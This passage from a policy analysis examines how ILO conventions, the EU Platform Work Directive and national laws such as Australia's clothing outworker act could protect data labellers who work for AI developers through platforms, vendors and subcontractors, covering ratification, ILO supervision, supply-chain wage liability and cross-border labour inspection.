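The gap on rejected tasks could cost labellers more. Article 15 allows a review when a platform withholds an amount that is *due*. A platform whose terms make payment due only for accepted tasks can argue that it owes nothing for a rejected task, so the labeller has no right to a review. The labeller could reply that this makes the safeguard useless in the cases where she needs it. National law could close the gap by treating the rejection itself as a decision open to review.

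A labeller who changes platforms would also get limited use from a right to see her data. She could request a record of three years' accurate work, but the next platform would not have to accept it and could make her repeat unpaid qualification tests.

### A strong floor or a list of losses

Tripathy judges the articles, some of them together, as eight wins, nine losses and four mixed results. The losses include classification, pay, social security and the review of automated decisions. De Stefano and Vogt judge the same text much more favourably, partly because they compare it with earlier international law, while Tripathy mostly compares it with earlier drafts and unions' demands. De Stefano had also prepared a draft Convention at the ITUC's request, so his favourable reading comes from someone close to the workers' side.

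Even in its weaker form, Article 15 would be an improvement for a self-employed labeller, who may previously have had no right to an explanation when a platform closed her account. Tripathy's criticism is more persuasive on pay, because even on a generous reading, a duty to consider a minimum wage is not a duty to provide one. Vogt understates the problem by treating Article 10 as the only guarantee that depends on employment status. Article 12 also ties social security to status, and Article 23 does the same for equal treatment in general.

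Employers wanted a Convention of broad principles and opposed a procedure for frequent revision because they thought it would create uncertainty for businesses. ITUC proposed an accelerated revision procedure so that the text could keep up with technology, but the adopted Convention doesn't include one. The World Employment Confederation said its industry was "reasonably satisfied", though it regretted that the Convention doesn't ban charging fees to jobseekers. Such a ban would have helped labellers.

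The United States objected more broadly, with its representative telling the conference, as quoted by Dawn, that "overly rigid rules hinder innovation" and harm the workers they are meant to help. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the rules on automated systems, which could impose costs on a small platform. It is less persuasive for pay and classification, where the Convention leaves most choices to governments. The Convention also does not require fixed shifts or prevent labellers from working at home. India, the country of Case C, abstained.

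### What each Convention adds

Convention 193 does not replace the two older treaties, and more than one can apply to the same person. The labeller in Case A could be both a homeworker and a platform worker, and Convention 175 might also apply if a court found her to be a part-time employee. If the chain in Case C contains no platform, Convention 177 may be the only one of the three that applies.

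| Subject | Convention 193: platform work | Convention 177: home work | Convention 175: part-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Platform workers of any employment status, wherever they work | Homeworkers who are not truly independent, with or without a platform | Employees whose normal hours are shorter than a comparable full-timer's, with or without a platform |
| Pay | Sums due in full and on time; minimum wage for employees only | Promotion of equal treatment with other wage earners | Basic wage in proportion to the full-timer's |
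| Paid leave and sick leave | No specific rule | No specific rule; guidance in Recommendation 184 | Conditions equivalent to the full-timer's, subject to thresholds |
| Maternity | Only through social security for workers of the same status | Promotion of equal protection | Equivalent conditions |
| Safety | Prevention of harm and a right to leave serious danger | Safety laws adapted to home work | The same protection as full-timers |
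| Automated management | Information, explanation and review | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Loss of work | Ban on discriminatory or unlawful deactivation and termination | No specific rule | Equivalent conditions on dismissal, subject to thresholds |
| Practical guidance | No Recommendation yet | Recommendation 184, including piece rates, costs and rejected work | Recommendation 182, including schedules and extra hours |

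## Which states are bound, and how the ILO supervises them

India, Kenya and the Philippines have ratified neither the Home Work Convention nor the Part-Time Work Convention, and the Platform Economy Convention is not yet in force. For now, their governments have no duties under these three treaties to the labellers in Cases A, B and C. They do have duties under older ILO Conventions, and a few others as ILO members.

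### Ten countries and four Conventions

The table covers six countries where people label data and four where AI developers are based. It includes Convention 81, the ILO's 1947 treaty on labour inspection, because the other three treaties do little for workers in a state without inspectors.

| Country | 177: home work | 175: part-time work | 81: labour inspection | Government's vote on 193 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
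| Kenya | No | No | Yes | Not against |
| Philippines | No | No | Not by 2022 | Not against |
| India | No | No | Yes | Abstained |
| Ghana | No | No | Yes | Not against |
| Colombia | No | No | Yes | Not against |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes | Not against |
| United States | No | No | No | Against |
| United Kingdom | No | No | Yes | Abstained |
| China | No | No | No | For |
| France | No | No | Yes | For |

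"Not against" means that the government voted for Convention 193, abstained or missed the vote. According to Vogt, only the United States and New Zealand opposed it. Dawn names China and France among the supporters, and Britain and India among the abstainers. Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India's labour laws* reports that India's employer and worker delegates, unlike its government, voted in favour.

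Neither older treaty binds any of the ten states, and few other states have ratified them. *Convention concerning home work*, an entry in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 13 parties to Convention 177, ten of them in Europe. Ten states had ratified by the end of 2012, followed by Slovenia and Antigua and Barbuda in 2021 and Spain in 2022. The database lists 21 parties to Convention 175, most recently Uzbekistan, which ratified in January 2025. Six states have ratified both conventions, so 28 of the ILO's 187 members are bound by at least one.

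Argentina, which ratified Convention 177 in 2006, is probably the most relevant of these states for labellers, since specialists there can earn about $20 an hour training AI systems. If a vendor moves a project from Argentina to Colombia, the work goes to a country with no duties under the Convention. No treaty prevents this, and the vendor may have good reasons for it, such as lower rates.

Convention 81 has much wider support. Seven of the ten states have ratified it and so must maintain a labour inspectorate. But the treaty has separate parts for industry and commerce, and a state may exclude the part on commerce. India did so, which means its obligations might not cover a labelling office if the authorities class it as a commercial workplace.

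### When Convention 193 could take effect

Under Article 27 of the adopted text, Convention 193 comes into force 12 months after the ILO registers the second ratification. For each state that ratifies later, it comes into force 12 months after the ILO registers that state's ratification.

The two older Conventions came into force in the same way. Finland ratified Convention 177 in June 1998 and Ireland in April 1999, so it took effect in April 2000, nearly four years after its adoption. Convention 175, whose first two parties were Mauritius and Cyprus, took almost as long. At that pace, Convention 193 would come into force in early 2030.

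No state appears to have registered a ratification of Convention 193 by early December 2026, but Brazil has started the process. Lemos and Carvalho (2026) report in *Governo envia ao Congresso proposta de ratificação da Convenção 193 da OIT* that the government has sent the Convention to Congress, where it needs 60 per cent of the votes in the legislative houses. Under Brazil's constitution, a human rights treaty has the rank of a constitutional amendment if both houses approve it by this majority in two rounds of voting. If Brazil and one other state registered their ratifications by June 2027, the Convention would bind both from June 2028 and would then cover Brazil's platform labellers.

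Uruguay is a possible second state. Its deputy labour minister, Hugo Barretto, said the government was considering ratification (Barrios, 2026, *Ministerio de Trabajo analiza adaptar las normas ante una IA*). Union leaders in Mauritius met their labour minister on 7 September to press for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, published by BWI, an international federation of building and wood workers' unions. In the Philippines, the country of Case A, a labour group has also called for ratification (Ecaldre, 2026, *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention*). But such campaigns are much weaker evidence that a state will ratify than a bill before its parliament.

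The votes in Geneva do not reliably predict which states will ratify Convention 193. France voted for it but has not ratified either of the older treaties. Argentina, a party to Convention 177, abstained on the new one, according to Human Rights Watch. India's government argued during the negotiations that countries needed room to develop their own rules, so India seems unlikely to ratify early. The United States has often declined to ratify ILO Conventions, including some it did not oppose.

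Under Article 28, a state that ratifies the Convention may withdraw only after the Convention has been in force for ten years, and withdrawal takes effect a year later. If the Convention came into force in June 2028, Brazil would remain bound until at least June 2039. A state that does not withdraw in the year after the ten-year period is bound for another ten years. This gives labellers some protection against a change of government, although a new government could still enforce the rules badly.

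### What every ILO member owes

Some duties apply without ratification. Under the ILO's Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work, adopted in 1998, membership itself obliges a state to respect, promote and realise certain principles in good faith. There were four at first, and the Conference added the fifth in 2022:

- freedom of association and collective bargaining
- an end to forced labour
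- an end to child labour
- an end to discrimination at work
- a safe and healthy working environment

Article 3 of Convention 193 repeats all five for the platform economy. If a state ratifies the Convention, they would become treaty duties towards platform workers in particular.

The right to organise is probably the most useful of the five principles to labellers. The ILO's supervisory bodies hold that it does not depend on an employment contract, so it extends to the self-employed. The labeller in Case A could join a union even if a court agreed with the platform that she is a contractor. The principle on safety is also relevant to labellers who look at violent images all day. The principle on child labour could matter where relatives share an account, because the platform may not know how old the person labelling is.

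It is less clear whether the ILO's main treaty on discrimination, Convention 111, covers the platform's cap on the share of tasks going to Venezuelans. The convention prohibits distinctions based on "national extraction", which refers to a person's origins rather than their current citizenship. The platform might say that it was limiting workers by country of residence, and a union would then have to argue that the effect was much the same.

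None of the five principles covers the minimum wage, working hours, paid leave or notice of dismissal. A labeller who earns six cents a task cannot challenge that rate under the Declaration and can only ask the state to protect her right to bargain for a better one.

A state that has not ratified a fundamental Convention must still respect its principle, but is not bound by its detailed rules. It reports to the ILO each year on obstacles to ratification and on its progress, and the ILO may offer help. The United States has ratified only two of the ten fundamental Conventions, those on the abolition of forced labour and the worst forms of child labour. India and China have ratified neither of the two main treaties on organising and bargaining, Conventions 87 and 98. Kenya has ratified 98 but not 87.

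The ILO can also ask members about treaties they have not ratified. The Committee of Experts uses the replies to write General Surveys of law and practice on chosen subjects. These surveys covered part-time work in 2018 and home work in 2020. A survey can show that a country's law leaves homeworkers out, but it creates no duty to include them.

### From a government's report to a public hearing

For ratified Conventions, supervision starts with a report from the government. Under the ILO's current cycle, governments report on most Conventions every six years, and on the fundamental ones and a few others, including Convention 81, every three years. If Argentina adopted a home work policy that excluded everyone who labels data through a platform, it would have to describe that policy in its next report on Convention 177.

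The government must also send a copy to the country's main employers' and workers' organisations, which can submit comments. For labellers this may be the most important step, because the ILO does not inspect workplaces. If no union comments, the Committee of Experts may have only the government's account. An Argentine union could send the Committee contracts, pay records and evidence that platforms control the work.

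The Committee has 20 members and meets towards the end of each year to compare the country's law and practice with the treaty. It usually raises technical points in a direct request to the government. For more serious or persistent failures, it usually makes an observation, which appears in its annual report. Argentina, for example, might first receive a direct request for information on how its policy applied to platform labellers, and then an observation some years later if it did not answer.

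The following June, a committee of government, employer and worker representatives at the International Labour Conference chooses about two dozen cases from the annual report for public discussion. A representative of the government concerned has to explain the problem, and the committee then adopts conclusions, which may ask the state to change its law or accept an ILO mission. The list is short, so a dispute about home work policy would compete for a place with cases such as violence against trade unionists.

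In June 2025 the Philippine labour department announced that the country was no longer under intensive ILO scrutiny, after two years of review over freedom of association and reports of union harassment. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines cleared from global labor review as it leads platform economy standards* (2025) quotes the labour secretary presenting the decision as a sign of significant progress. At that month's International Labour Conference, delegates elected the head of the Philippine delegation to chair the new committee on platform work.

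The Philippines has ratified Convention 98, which the Committee of Experts considers to cover self-employed workers too. A Filipino union could therefore tell the Committee that platform labellers cannot bargain collectively, without waiting for the Philippines to ratify Convention 193.

Supervision of Convention 193 is some years away. If the Convention took effect in June 2028, the first reports would normally be due in 2029, and the Committee of Experts could examine them that winter and publish its comments in early 2030. In its first report, a state must also list any platforms or workers it has excluded and give the views of the organisations it consulted, so unions would have an early chance to object if a government left out labellers. Vogt expects the Committee to fill gaps in the text through its interpretations over time, which could settle whether the vendor in Case B counts as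 a platform.

### Who can bring a case

The ILO has three further procedures, which do not depend on the reporting cycle. Its Governing Body, the executive council of government, employer and worker representatives, oversees them.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Must the state have ratified the Convention? | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | A national or international organisation of workers or employers | Yes | Usually three members of the Governing Body |
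| Complaint | Another state that has ratified the same Convention, a delegate to the Conference, or the Governing Body itself | Yes | A commission of inquiry, if the Governing Body appoints one |
| Freedom of association case | An organisation of workers or employers, or a government | No | The Committee on Freedom of Association |

An individual labeller cannot use any of these procedures herself. She needs an organisation to file for her, and the case is always against a state, even if a company caused the harm.

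In the Argentine example, a union could make a representation that the government had broken Convention 177 by leaving out platform labellers. The Governing Body would normally appoint one government, one employer and one worker member to examine it. They would ask the government for a reply and then recommend conclusions. If the Governing Body found the reply unsatisfactory, it could publish the representation and the reply. The Committee of Experts then usually follows up on what the state does. An Indian union could not make such a representation for the labeller in Case C, because India has not ratified the Convention.

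Complaints are for more serious cases, and commissions of inquiry are rare. One commission examined Venezuela, which many platform labellers come from. Employers' delegates complained in 2015 that the country was not complying with three Conventions, including one on setting minimum wages. The commission reported in 2019 that the government had breached all three, and called for proper consultation with employers and unions. Venezuela did not accept all the recommendations, and the Governing Body was still discussing its compliance in 2024. This process is too slow to help a labeller whose project lasts six weeks, but a change in how a country sets its minimum wage could help people who take up the work later.

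The Committee on Freedom of Association is the most accessible ILO supervisory body for the workers in Cases A, B and C. Since 1951 it has examined cases against ILO member states whether or not they have ratified the relevant Conventions. It decides for itself whether a group is a workers' organisation, so a government cannot block a case by refusing to register a union. This could help a group such as Kenya's Data Labelers Association.

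The complaint has to be about organising or bargaining. Suppose the vendor in Case B refused to renew the contracts of labellers who had joined a union, and Kenyan law gave them no effective remedy. A union could argue that Kenya had failed to protect freedom of association. The Committee might ask the government to investigate and to seek the workers' reinstatement. It would not take up a complaint that the vendor paid too little or ended contracts early to avoid paying benefits, unless the vendor had done so to punish union members.

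### What the ILO's comments can change

The Committee of Experts has the most influence where a treaty is vague, and Convention 177 is vague about telework and about what a national policy should contain. The Committee's reply to the Netherlands on telework is more useful to labellers than its criticism of Finland's policy, because the reply brings people who permanently work at home on a computer under the treaty. A union in Argentina or Spain could cite the reply against its own government, since the same definition applies there.

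In both comments, the Committee asks for something that a government could supply with fairly little effort. Finland could satisfy the Committee with a policy document that did little for homeworkers' pay, because the Convention requires states only to promote equal treatment. The comments are also not binding. The ILO Constitution gives the International Court of Justice the final say on what a Convention means, and a government may repeat its own interpretation in its next report.

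Ratification may change more than the ILO's later comments do. Bulgaria ratified Convention 177 in 2009 and added rules on home work to its Labour Code in 2011. The Convention may not have been the cause, since Bulgarian employers and unions had also been negotiating on the subject. But a labeller can rely on a labour code in a dispute with her employer, and she usually cannot rely on ILO comments.

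No ILO body can fine a state or company, overturn a national court's judgment, award a labeller her unpaid wages, or order a platform to restore her account. If a state ignores a commission of inquiry, Article 33 of the ILO Constitution allows the Governing Body to recommend that the Conference take action to secure compliance. The Conference first took such action in 2000, over forced labour in Myanmar, when it asked governments, employers and unions to review their relations with the country. It has done so very rarely since, and a government that neglected its home work policy would have little reason to fear it.

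## Dividing responsibility among the AI developer, the vendor and the subcontractor

Suppose the subcontractor in Case C accepts several batches of labels, owes the labeller $200 for them, and then disappears. The AI developer has the labels and has paid the vendor. Under contract law alone, the labeller can claim only from the subcontractor, so she gets nothing, although two solvent companies have benefited from her work. *Contractual distancing* (Peetz, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which businesses use contracts to separate themselves legally from production while still trying to control the labour.

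Lawmakers can make one firm answer for everything, or give the firms separate duties, such as pay for one and safety for another. They can make a firm higher up pay only if the one below defaults. Or they can impose joint and several liability, which lets the worker claim the whole sum from any one of the firms and leaves them to divide the cost. To compare the rules below, suppose that India adopted each in turn. Enforcing an Indian court's order against a foreign company is a separate problem.

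### What ILO standards leave to the state

Article 8 of the Home Work Convention would not help the labeller, since India could comply with it by making the subcontractor solely responsible. Paragraph 18 of Recommendation 184 is more useful because it calls for the employer and the intermediary to be jointly and severally liable for a homeworker's pay. The ILO's 2021 report on home work explains that some homeworkers have no contact with the employer and depend on the intermediary to pay them. Joint and several liability lets them claim from the employer, the intermediary or both.

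Who owes the $200 then depends on who counts as the employer, which Convention 177 does not settle. The vendor owes the money if it is the employer. If the AI developer is the employer, the developer owes it, and perhaps the vendor does too, as a second intermediary. But if Indian law treated the subcontractor as the employer, the labeller could claim only from the subcontractor. The paragraph also covers only pay, so it would not require anyone to provide counselling to a labeller who had spent months viewing violent images.

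Convention 193 has a similar gap. Article 24 requires states to allocate responsibilities between platforms and intermediaries "to ensure compliance with the provisions of the Convention". If the vendor in Case C is a platform, the subcontractor is an intermediary. A law that made subcontractors solely responsible for pay would be hard to reconcile with that aim, because Article 10 requires states to ensure that workers receive in full what they are due. The labeller therefore has a better argument against the vendor than under Article 8 of Convention 177.

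She has no such argument against the AI developer, because the developer is the "recipient or requestor" of the service and Article 24 does not mention requestors. De Stefano values the definition of intermediaries because it makes subcontracting chains visible, but it covers only the part of the chain between the platform and the worker. Article 4, on safety, is wider and lets states give responsibilities to "other relevant actors", which could include a developer that decides whether to blur disturbing images before sending them out.

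A fourth ILO treaty, the Private Employment Agencies Convention (No. 181) of 1997, covers agencies that employ workers and make them available to another firm, which assigns and supervises their tasks. The state must allocate responsibilities between the agency and this "user enterprise" in nine areas, including minimum wages, working time, safety and workers' claims when an agency becomes insolvent. The treaty fits the staffing subcontractors that supply raters to GlobalLogic better than the subcontractor in Case C, which would be an agency only if it employed the labeller and the vendor directed her work. Even then, responsibility for the $200 would depend on how India divided the duties between the two firms.

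### The EU's rules for platforms

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than Convention 193. Where a platform uses intermediaries, EU states must give people who work through them the same protection under the Directive as people who contract with the platform directly. The states' measures must include joint and several liability "where appropriate".

Unlike Convention 193, the Directive also contains a presumption of employment, which applies once the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work. National law and practice, along with the European Court of Justice's rulings, determine which facts are enough. If the labeller in Case A lived in Lisbon, she would still have to produce some evidence of control, such as time limits or screen captures, but she would not have to disprove the platform's entire case that she is a contractor.

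The $200 is less clearly recoverable under the Directive. The rule on intermediaries extends the Directive's own protections, which mainly concern employment status and automated management, so an EU state could arguably comply without making a platform pay a subcontractor's debts. The Directive also does not make the client liable, so the AI developer would owe nothing unless it was itself the platform.

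The Directive applies to work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it covers a labeller in Lisbon working for a Californian platform but not one in India working for a Parisian platform. EU states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so courts have had little time to apply it.

### How some countries deal with missing wages

Several countries have rules on who pays when an intermediary does not. The ILO report describes the rules in France, Paraguay and the Australian state of Victoria. French Business Law's *Article L7413-1 of the French Labour Code* translates the French rule, and Jur.ph's *Rule XIV of the Rules Implementing Book III of the Labor Code* summarises the Philippine rule.

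| Place | Rule | Who would owe the $200 |
|---|---|---|
| France | The client must apply employees' legal protections to a homeworker, even if it uses an intermediary | The vendor or the AI developer, whichever counts as the client |
| Philippines | The employer is jointly and severally liable if a contractor or subcontractor does not pay | The vendor, if it counts as the employer |
| Paraguay | An intermediary that conceals whom it acts for shares the employer's liability | The employer, and also the vanished subcontractor |
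| Victoria, for clothing | A firm that gives out work is liable unless the subcontractor has stated in writing that it paid everyone | The vendor, unless it has such a statement and no reason to doubt it |

The French and Philippine rules still depend on deciding which company is the client or employer. In the Philippines, a regional labour official can decide homeworkers' claims of up to 5,000 pesos. The labeller's $200 claim is more than twice that, so she would have to go to the National Labor Relations Commission. Mexico and the Dominican Republic prohibit intermediaries in home work. A ban might have kept the subcontractor out of the chain, but it does not by itself establish who must pay the labeller.

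### Australia's law for clothing outworkers

Australia has gone furthest in writing a rule for the whole supply chain. The rule covers outworkers, who make clothes, textiles or shoes at home or elsewhere outside ordinary business premises. Most were migrant women, and firms often required them to register as independent businesses before giving them work. Australia's *Fair Work Amendment (Textile, Clothing and Footwear Industry) Act 2012* treats these contractors as employees for most purposes of national labour law. Whoever engages an outworker directly counts as her employer, so she does not have to show that she lacks independence.

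The Act builds on an industry award, which sets binding minimum pay and conditions. Under the award, any business that gives clothing work to someone else is a principal and must register with a public board. A principal may not pass work to an unregistered principal. Principals must also keep records of each order and file a quarterly list of the people and firms they have given work to.

*Innovative Legislation in Australia Protects Homeworkers in the Garment and Footwear Sector* (Wiles and Macpherson, 2023) describes the further duties of a principal that deals directly with an outworker. The principal must give her a written agreement, in a language she understands, for either a full 38-hour week or a part-time week of at least 15 hours, or ten if the union agrees. For each order, it must record the sewing time per garment and the hours needed. A labelling firm could similarly record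 the minutes per task. The labeller in Case C would then have a document to prove what the subcontractor owed her.

An outworker who has not been paid can claim the money from firms further up the chain. She sends a written demand to a firm that she reasonably believes is indirectly responsible. The demand states the sum, who failed to pay it, what the work was and why the firm is liable. The firm has at least 14 days to pay. If it does not, the outworker, her union or a government inspector can go to court within six years of the date the money was due. The firm must then prove that it owes nothing, or less than she claims.

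Under an equivalent law for labelling, the woman in Case C could demand her $200 from either the vendor or the AI developer. If $120 of it was for ranking one developer's chatbot answers and $80 was for tagging another's images, each developer would be liable only for its own part, while the vendor that passed on both orders would be liable for the full $200.

A firm that pays a labeller's wage claim can sue the subcontractor for the money or deduct it from what the firm still owes the subcontractor. If the vendor pays a labeller $200 and still owes the subcontractor $150, it can deduct the $150 and loses only $50. The AI developer cannot deduct the money this way because its contract is with the vendor. The Act allows it to protect itself by having the vendor agree in advance to reimburse it for wage claims.

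The labeller must first find out whom to write to, and she may not know either company's name. In Australia, the union can use the award's records to trace the supply chain for her.

### What the Australian law has achieved

The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from people who fought for or against the law. The Department of Employment's *Post-implementation Review of the Fair Work Amendment (Textile, Clothing and Footwear Industry)* (2014) found no evidence that anyone had used the rules in the first two years to recover money from firms further up the supply chain, though the Department thought the rules might deter underpayment. Only 61 principals, with 105 outworkers in total, had registered since the Act took effect. Estimates of the total number of outworkers ranged from 12,000 to 40,000, so fewer than one in a hundred worked for these firms. The Department had almost no independent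 data and relied heavily on 51 submissions. By then, the coalition whose senators had opposed the Act was in government.

Wiles and Macpherson, officers of the outworkers' union, are more positive. They acknowledge that most companies they audit break the rules to some extent. But the union can usually negotiate a settlement for the whole chain, including back pay, and the possibility of a claim further up the chain gives it a strong bargaining position with fashion houses. One outworker, Nancy, used to be paid per garment and now has a signed agreement with regular part-time hours. Such settlements could explain why the Department found no formal claims, but Wiles and Macpherson do not say how much money has been recovered in total.

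The Fair Work Ombudsman's *TCF campaign recovers $80,000 for workers* (2019) reports audits of 371 clothing, textile and footwear businesses, most of them chosen because they seemed likely to break the rules. Fifty-two per cent complied fully. Inspectors recovered A$84,846 for 138 workers, an average of about A$615 each. These figures are not limited to outworkers and do not show whether any of the money came from firms higher up the chain. The Ombudsman's *Textile clothing footwear compliance phase campaign report* notes that an earlier audit programme found limited record keeping, which added to the risk of exploitation, and struggled to identify outworkers.

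*Protecting Homeworkers in the Garment and Footwear Sector* (2025), from WIEGO, an international network that supports informal workers, describes a method the union developed to find outworkers. Union officers ask a fashion house for a year's orders, including the time each garment takes, and calculate how many full-time workers the orders required. If the orders required 12 workers and the factory has five, the other seven are often outworkers. Meanwhile, other union staff, most of them former outworkers, meet the women at home. The union never tells a company what an outworker has said, so that the company cannot punish her by withholding work.

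The calculation would work for labelling too. Suppose a subcontractor delivers 36,000 rankings in six weeks, each of which takes four minutes:

hours needed = 36,000 × 4 ÷ 60 = 2,400

full-time workers needed = 2,400 ÷ (6 weeks × 40 hours) = 10

If the subcontractor reports only four full-time labellers, work equivalent to six full-time jobs is unaccounted for. Unrecorded homeworkers may have done it, but the reported labellers may also have worked very long hours or let a chatbot choose the labels. A union would need access to task records to find out. The Australian union can enter clothing workplaces to inspect documents even if it has no members there, but a labelling vendor may keep its records on a server in another country.

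### Whether an AI developer has enough control

The Australian Act exempts a retailer that sells the finished goods if it has no right to "supervise or otherwise control" the work before delivery. Wiles and Macpherson regard this as the main limit on claims against companies higher in the supply chain. An AI developer is not much like such a retailer, because it uses the labels to build its own product instead of reselling them. It is closer to a fashion house, which uses sewing to turn its designs into clothes. A law closely modelled on the Act would therefore probably make the developer liable whether or not it controlled the work.

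A government might instead exempt any buyer that lacks control, in which case the developer's instructions and quality checks would matter. The Australian wording concerns a *right* to control, so a developer with the power to intervene could not escape liability by never using it. But the control must be over how people do the work, and specifying the result is not enough. The table applies this distinction to powers a developer might have under its contract with a vendor.

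| The developer's power | Does it suggest control before delivery? |
|---|---|
| Describes what a good label looks like | Not by itself |
| Dictates each step a labeller must follow | Yes |
| Rejects bad labels after delivery | Not by itself |
| Reviews samples during the work and orders corrections | Yes |
| Limits the time for each task | Yes |
| Assigns tasks through its own system | Probably |
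| Has individual labellers removed from the project | Yes |

The hardest case is an order delivered in batches. If the developer rejects a third of the first batch and sends new guidelines, it has checked work after delivery but also changed how people will label the second batch. The developer has a weaker claim to be an ordinary customer complaining about one order before placing the next when the same people are labelling both batches for the same six-week project.

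Some developers would struggle with this test. A former rater said that a Google project manager told workers to reduce their times or lose their jobs. If that is accurate, it is control over the work itself. A developer that sends guidelines to a vendor and tests only the final dataset would have a better case for exemption. Under the Australian burden of proof, the developer would have to prove that its role was this limited, probably by producing a contract that the labeller could not otherwise see.

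An exemption based on control could also lead a developer to give up its right to inspect the work in order to avoid wage claims. The developer would then be less likely to notice unpaid labellers. Lawmakers could avoid this by making firms liable if they order labels made to their specifications, however closely they supervise the work.

### The case against liability at the top

Some buyers have very little control. A start-up that orders 5,000 labels from a large platform cannot set the platform's rates or choose its subcontractors. Even a large developer may never have heard of the subcontractor in Case C. If the labeller claims $200 from the developer, it cannot easily check whether she did the work or whether the subcontractor paid her in cash before it vanished. The developer has already paid the vendor, yet the Australian rule would require it to disprove her claim.

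Australian businesses raised similar objections. They told the Department of Employment that they feared liability for the actions of firms they didn't know or control, and some said the law had driven work abroad. The Department estimated the cost to business at A$4.52 million a year, or A$2.79 million after savings to individuals, but warned that these figures were only a guide because they relied on assumptions and limited information. One employer calculated that paperwork for a machinist hired for ten weeks added about 14.5 per cent to the cost of making the clothes. Nearly all of that increase came from the tasks involved in treating her as an employee, such as checking her home for safety and arranging her pension, rather than from liability for other firms' debts.

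The Act is also hard to blame for the industry's decline. The number of employees fell by an average of 7.2 per cent a year in the decade before the Act, then rose by 10 per cent in its first year, possibly because firms reclassified contractors as employees. Cue Clothing and four other accredited firms said the law had not affected their operations, and they were pleased that competitors now had to bear the same costs.

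The threat of moving work abroad is more serious for data labelling than for garment making, because a vendor can send images to another country in seconds. Language limits this threat somewhat, since a developer that needs Hindi speakers will find most of them in India. But workers almost anywhere could outline pedestrians in images.

If every labeller had her own login, the system could record who completed which task and when, making claims easier to verify. This would not help if the subcontractor gave ten people the same password. Victoria's written statement protects honest buyers with little effort, but a subcontractor that plans to disappear will sign one anyway.

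These objections apply much less to the vendor, which chose the subcontractor, agreed its price and may still owe it money. There is a good case for making the vendor liable for the $200 in every such chain. A law could then let the labeller claim from the AI developer if the vendor did not pay within, say, 30 days, or immediately if the developer had controlled the work. Most developers would face few claims under this rule, and would have a reason to avoid vendors that might not pay.

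## Labour inspectors and courts when the work crosses borders

A rule that makes a vendor liable for a labeller's pay is of little use if nobody can find the vendor or make it pay. A labour inspector checking whether a factory in Manila pays the minimum wage can walk in, count the workers and ask for the wage book. Checking the platform in Case A is harder because the labeller works in her own home, her pay records may be on a server in California, and the platform may have no office in the Philippines.

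### Finding the work and the firm behind it

Inspectors often learn about problems from workers' complaints, but homeworkers have several reasons not to complain. The ILO found that many homeworkers in manufacturing are isolated, know little about their legal rights and do not think of themselves as workers. About 90 per cent of home-based workers in low- and middle-income countries work informally, so inspectors could not find most of them through tax and social security records.

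Registers are the usual solution. Germany's Home Work Act requires a business to notify the state labour authority before it first gives out home work, to keep lists of its homeworkers and any intermediaries, and to send copies of those lists to the authority. With a similar law, the inspector in Manila could start from a list of platforms and the number of labellers each one uses. But the firms most likely to underpay are also the least likely to register, as the small number of registered clothing firms in Australia suggests. A foreign platform might not know that the duty exists.

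The inspector in Case A can at least read the platform's terms, which should name the company that contracts with the labeller. That company may be a subsidiary in a third country. Philippine inspectors can enter an employer's premises and copy its records whenever work is going on there, but they can order payment only if an employment relationship exists. They would therefore have to decide that the labeller is an employee before ordering the platform to pay her, and the platform would probably contest that decision.

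Case C is harder because the labeller in India may know only the subcontractor's first name and phone number. Her best evidence is probably on her phone: messages with guidelines attached, file and project names, and payment records. An inspector might be able to trace the vendor from a project name, and the AI developer from the vendor's contract. If the subcontractor paid in cash and sent the files on a memory stick, the inspector might be unable to trace anyone beyond the labeller.

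### Entering the home

Convention 81, on labour inspection, allows inspectors to enter any workplace liable to inspection at any hour and without notice. Few people would accept such a power over a private home. Recommendation 184 suggests a compromise that lets inspectors enter the parts of a home where someone works, as far as national privacy law allows.

A labeller may have good reasons to refuse to let an inspector into her home. She may worry that the platform will close her account, that she has broken a non-disclosure agreement, or that her landlord does not allow paid work in the flat. Insisting on entry could also discourage other labellers from complaining. Talking to her by phone or meeting her elsewhere would avoid most of these problems.

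In Case A, a visit would add little in a dispute over pay, since the inspector would find only a desk and a laptop. Visits are more useful for checking safety, because the inspector could see whether the wiring is sound, whether children can see violent images on the screen, or whether a child is doing some of the labelling. In Case C, an inspector might also find a notebook of completed batches, which could be the only written record of the work.

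### Whether platform logs make inspection easier

A woman who sews at home leaves few records of her hours, so an inspector has to rely on her memory, the employer's records or a timed test of how long each garment takes. A labelling platform may record when a labeller logs in, when she opens and submits each task, what it pays her and which tasks it rejects. With access to this data, one inspector could check thousands of labellers without entering their homes.

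| What the inspector needs to know | Sewing at home | Case A | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | The employer's list, if there is one | The name on the account, unless people share it | The subcontractor's list, if there is one |
| Hours | An estimate from the number of garments | Login and task times | The vendor's log, if each labeller has her own login |
| Pay | A pay book or the worker's own notes | The platform's payment records | Phone transfers or the worker's own notes |
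| Conditions in the home | A visit or an interview | A visit or an interview | A visit or an interview |

The result still depends on which times the inspector uses. In Case A, the platform owed an employee another $6 a week if only task time counted, but $26 if waiting counted too. The platform also decides what the log contains. If its software logs labellers out after a minute without a task, the log omits most of their waiting, even though they may still be at their desks refreshing the page.

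Obtaining the log is as much a legal problem as a technical one. India's Code on Wages, in force since November 2025, lets governments set up inspection schemes in which officials request information electronically. That would work for a vendor with an office in Bengaluru, but a foreign platform could ignore the request or argue that its data is commercially sensitive. Mexico's government objected to such a use of Article 24 of Convention 193 during the negotiations, as De Stefano notes.

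If the platform refuses, the inspector could ask labellers to request their own data under privacy law or, in states that ratify Convention 193, under rules based on its Article 16. Records from 20 or 30 labellers could show that a platform routinely left out waiting time, though they would not prove what everyone earned.

Inspectors could therefore check pay and hours more easily for online home work than for sewing done at home, as long as the state can obtain the records. In Case C, a shared password would remove most of this advantage, though an inspector who found 70 hours of work recorded for one person in a single day would still know that several people had used the account.

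### Collecting money from a firm abroad

Suppose the inspector decides that the platform in Case A owes the labeller money and also fines the platform. If the platform has a subsidiary or bank account in the Philippines, or clients there who owe it money, a court may be able to order payment from those sources. Otherwise, collecting the money will require help from a court in the platform's own country.

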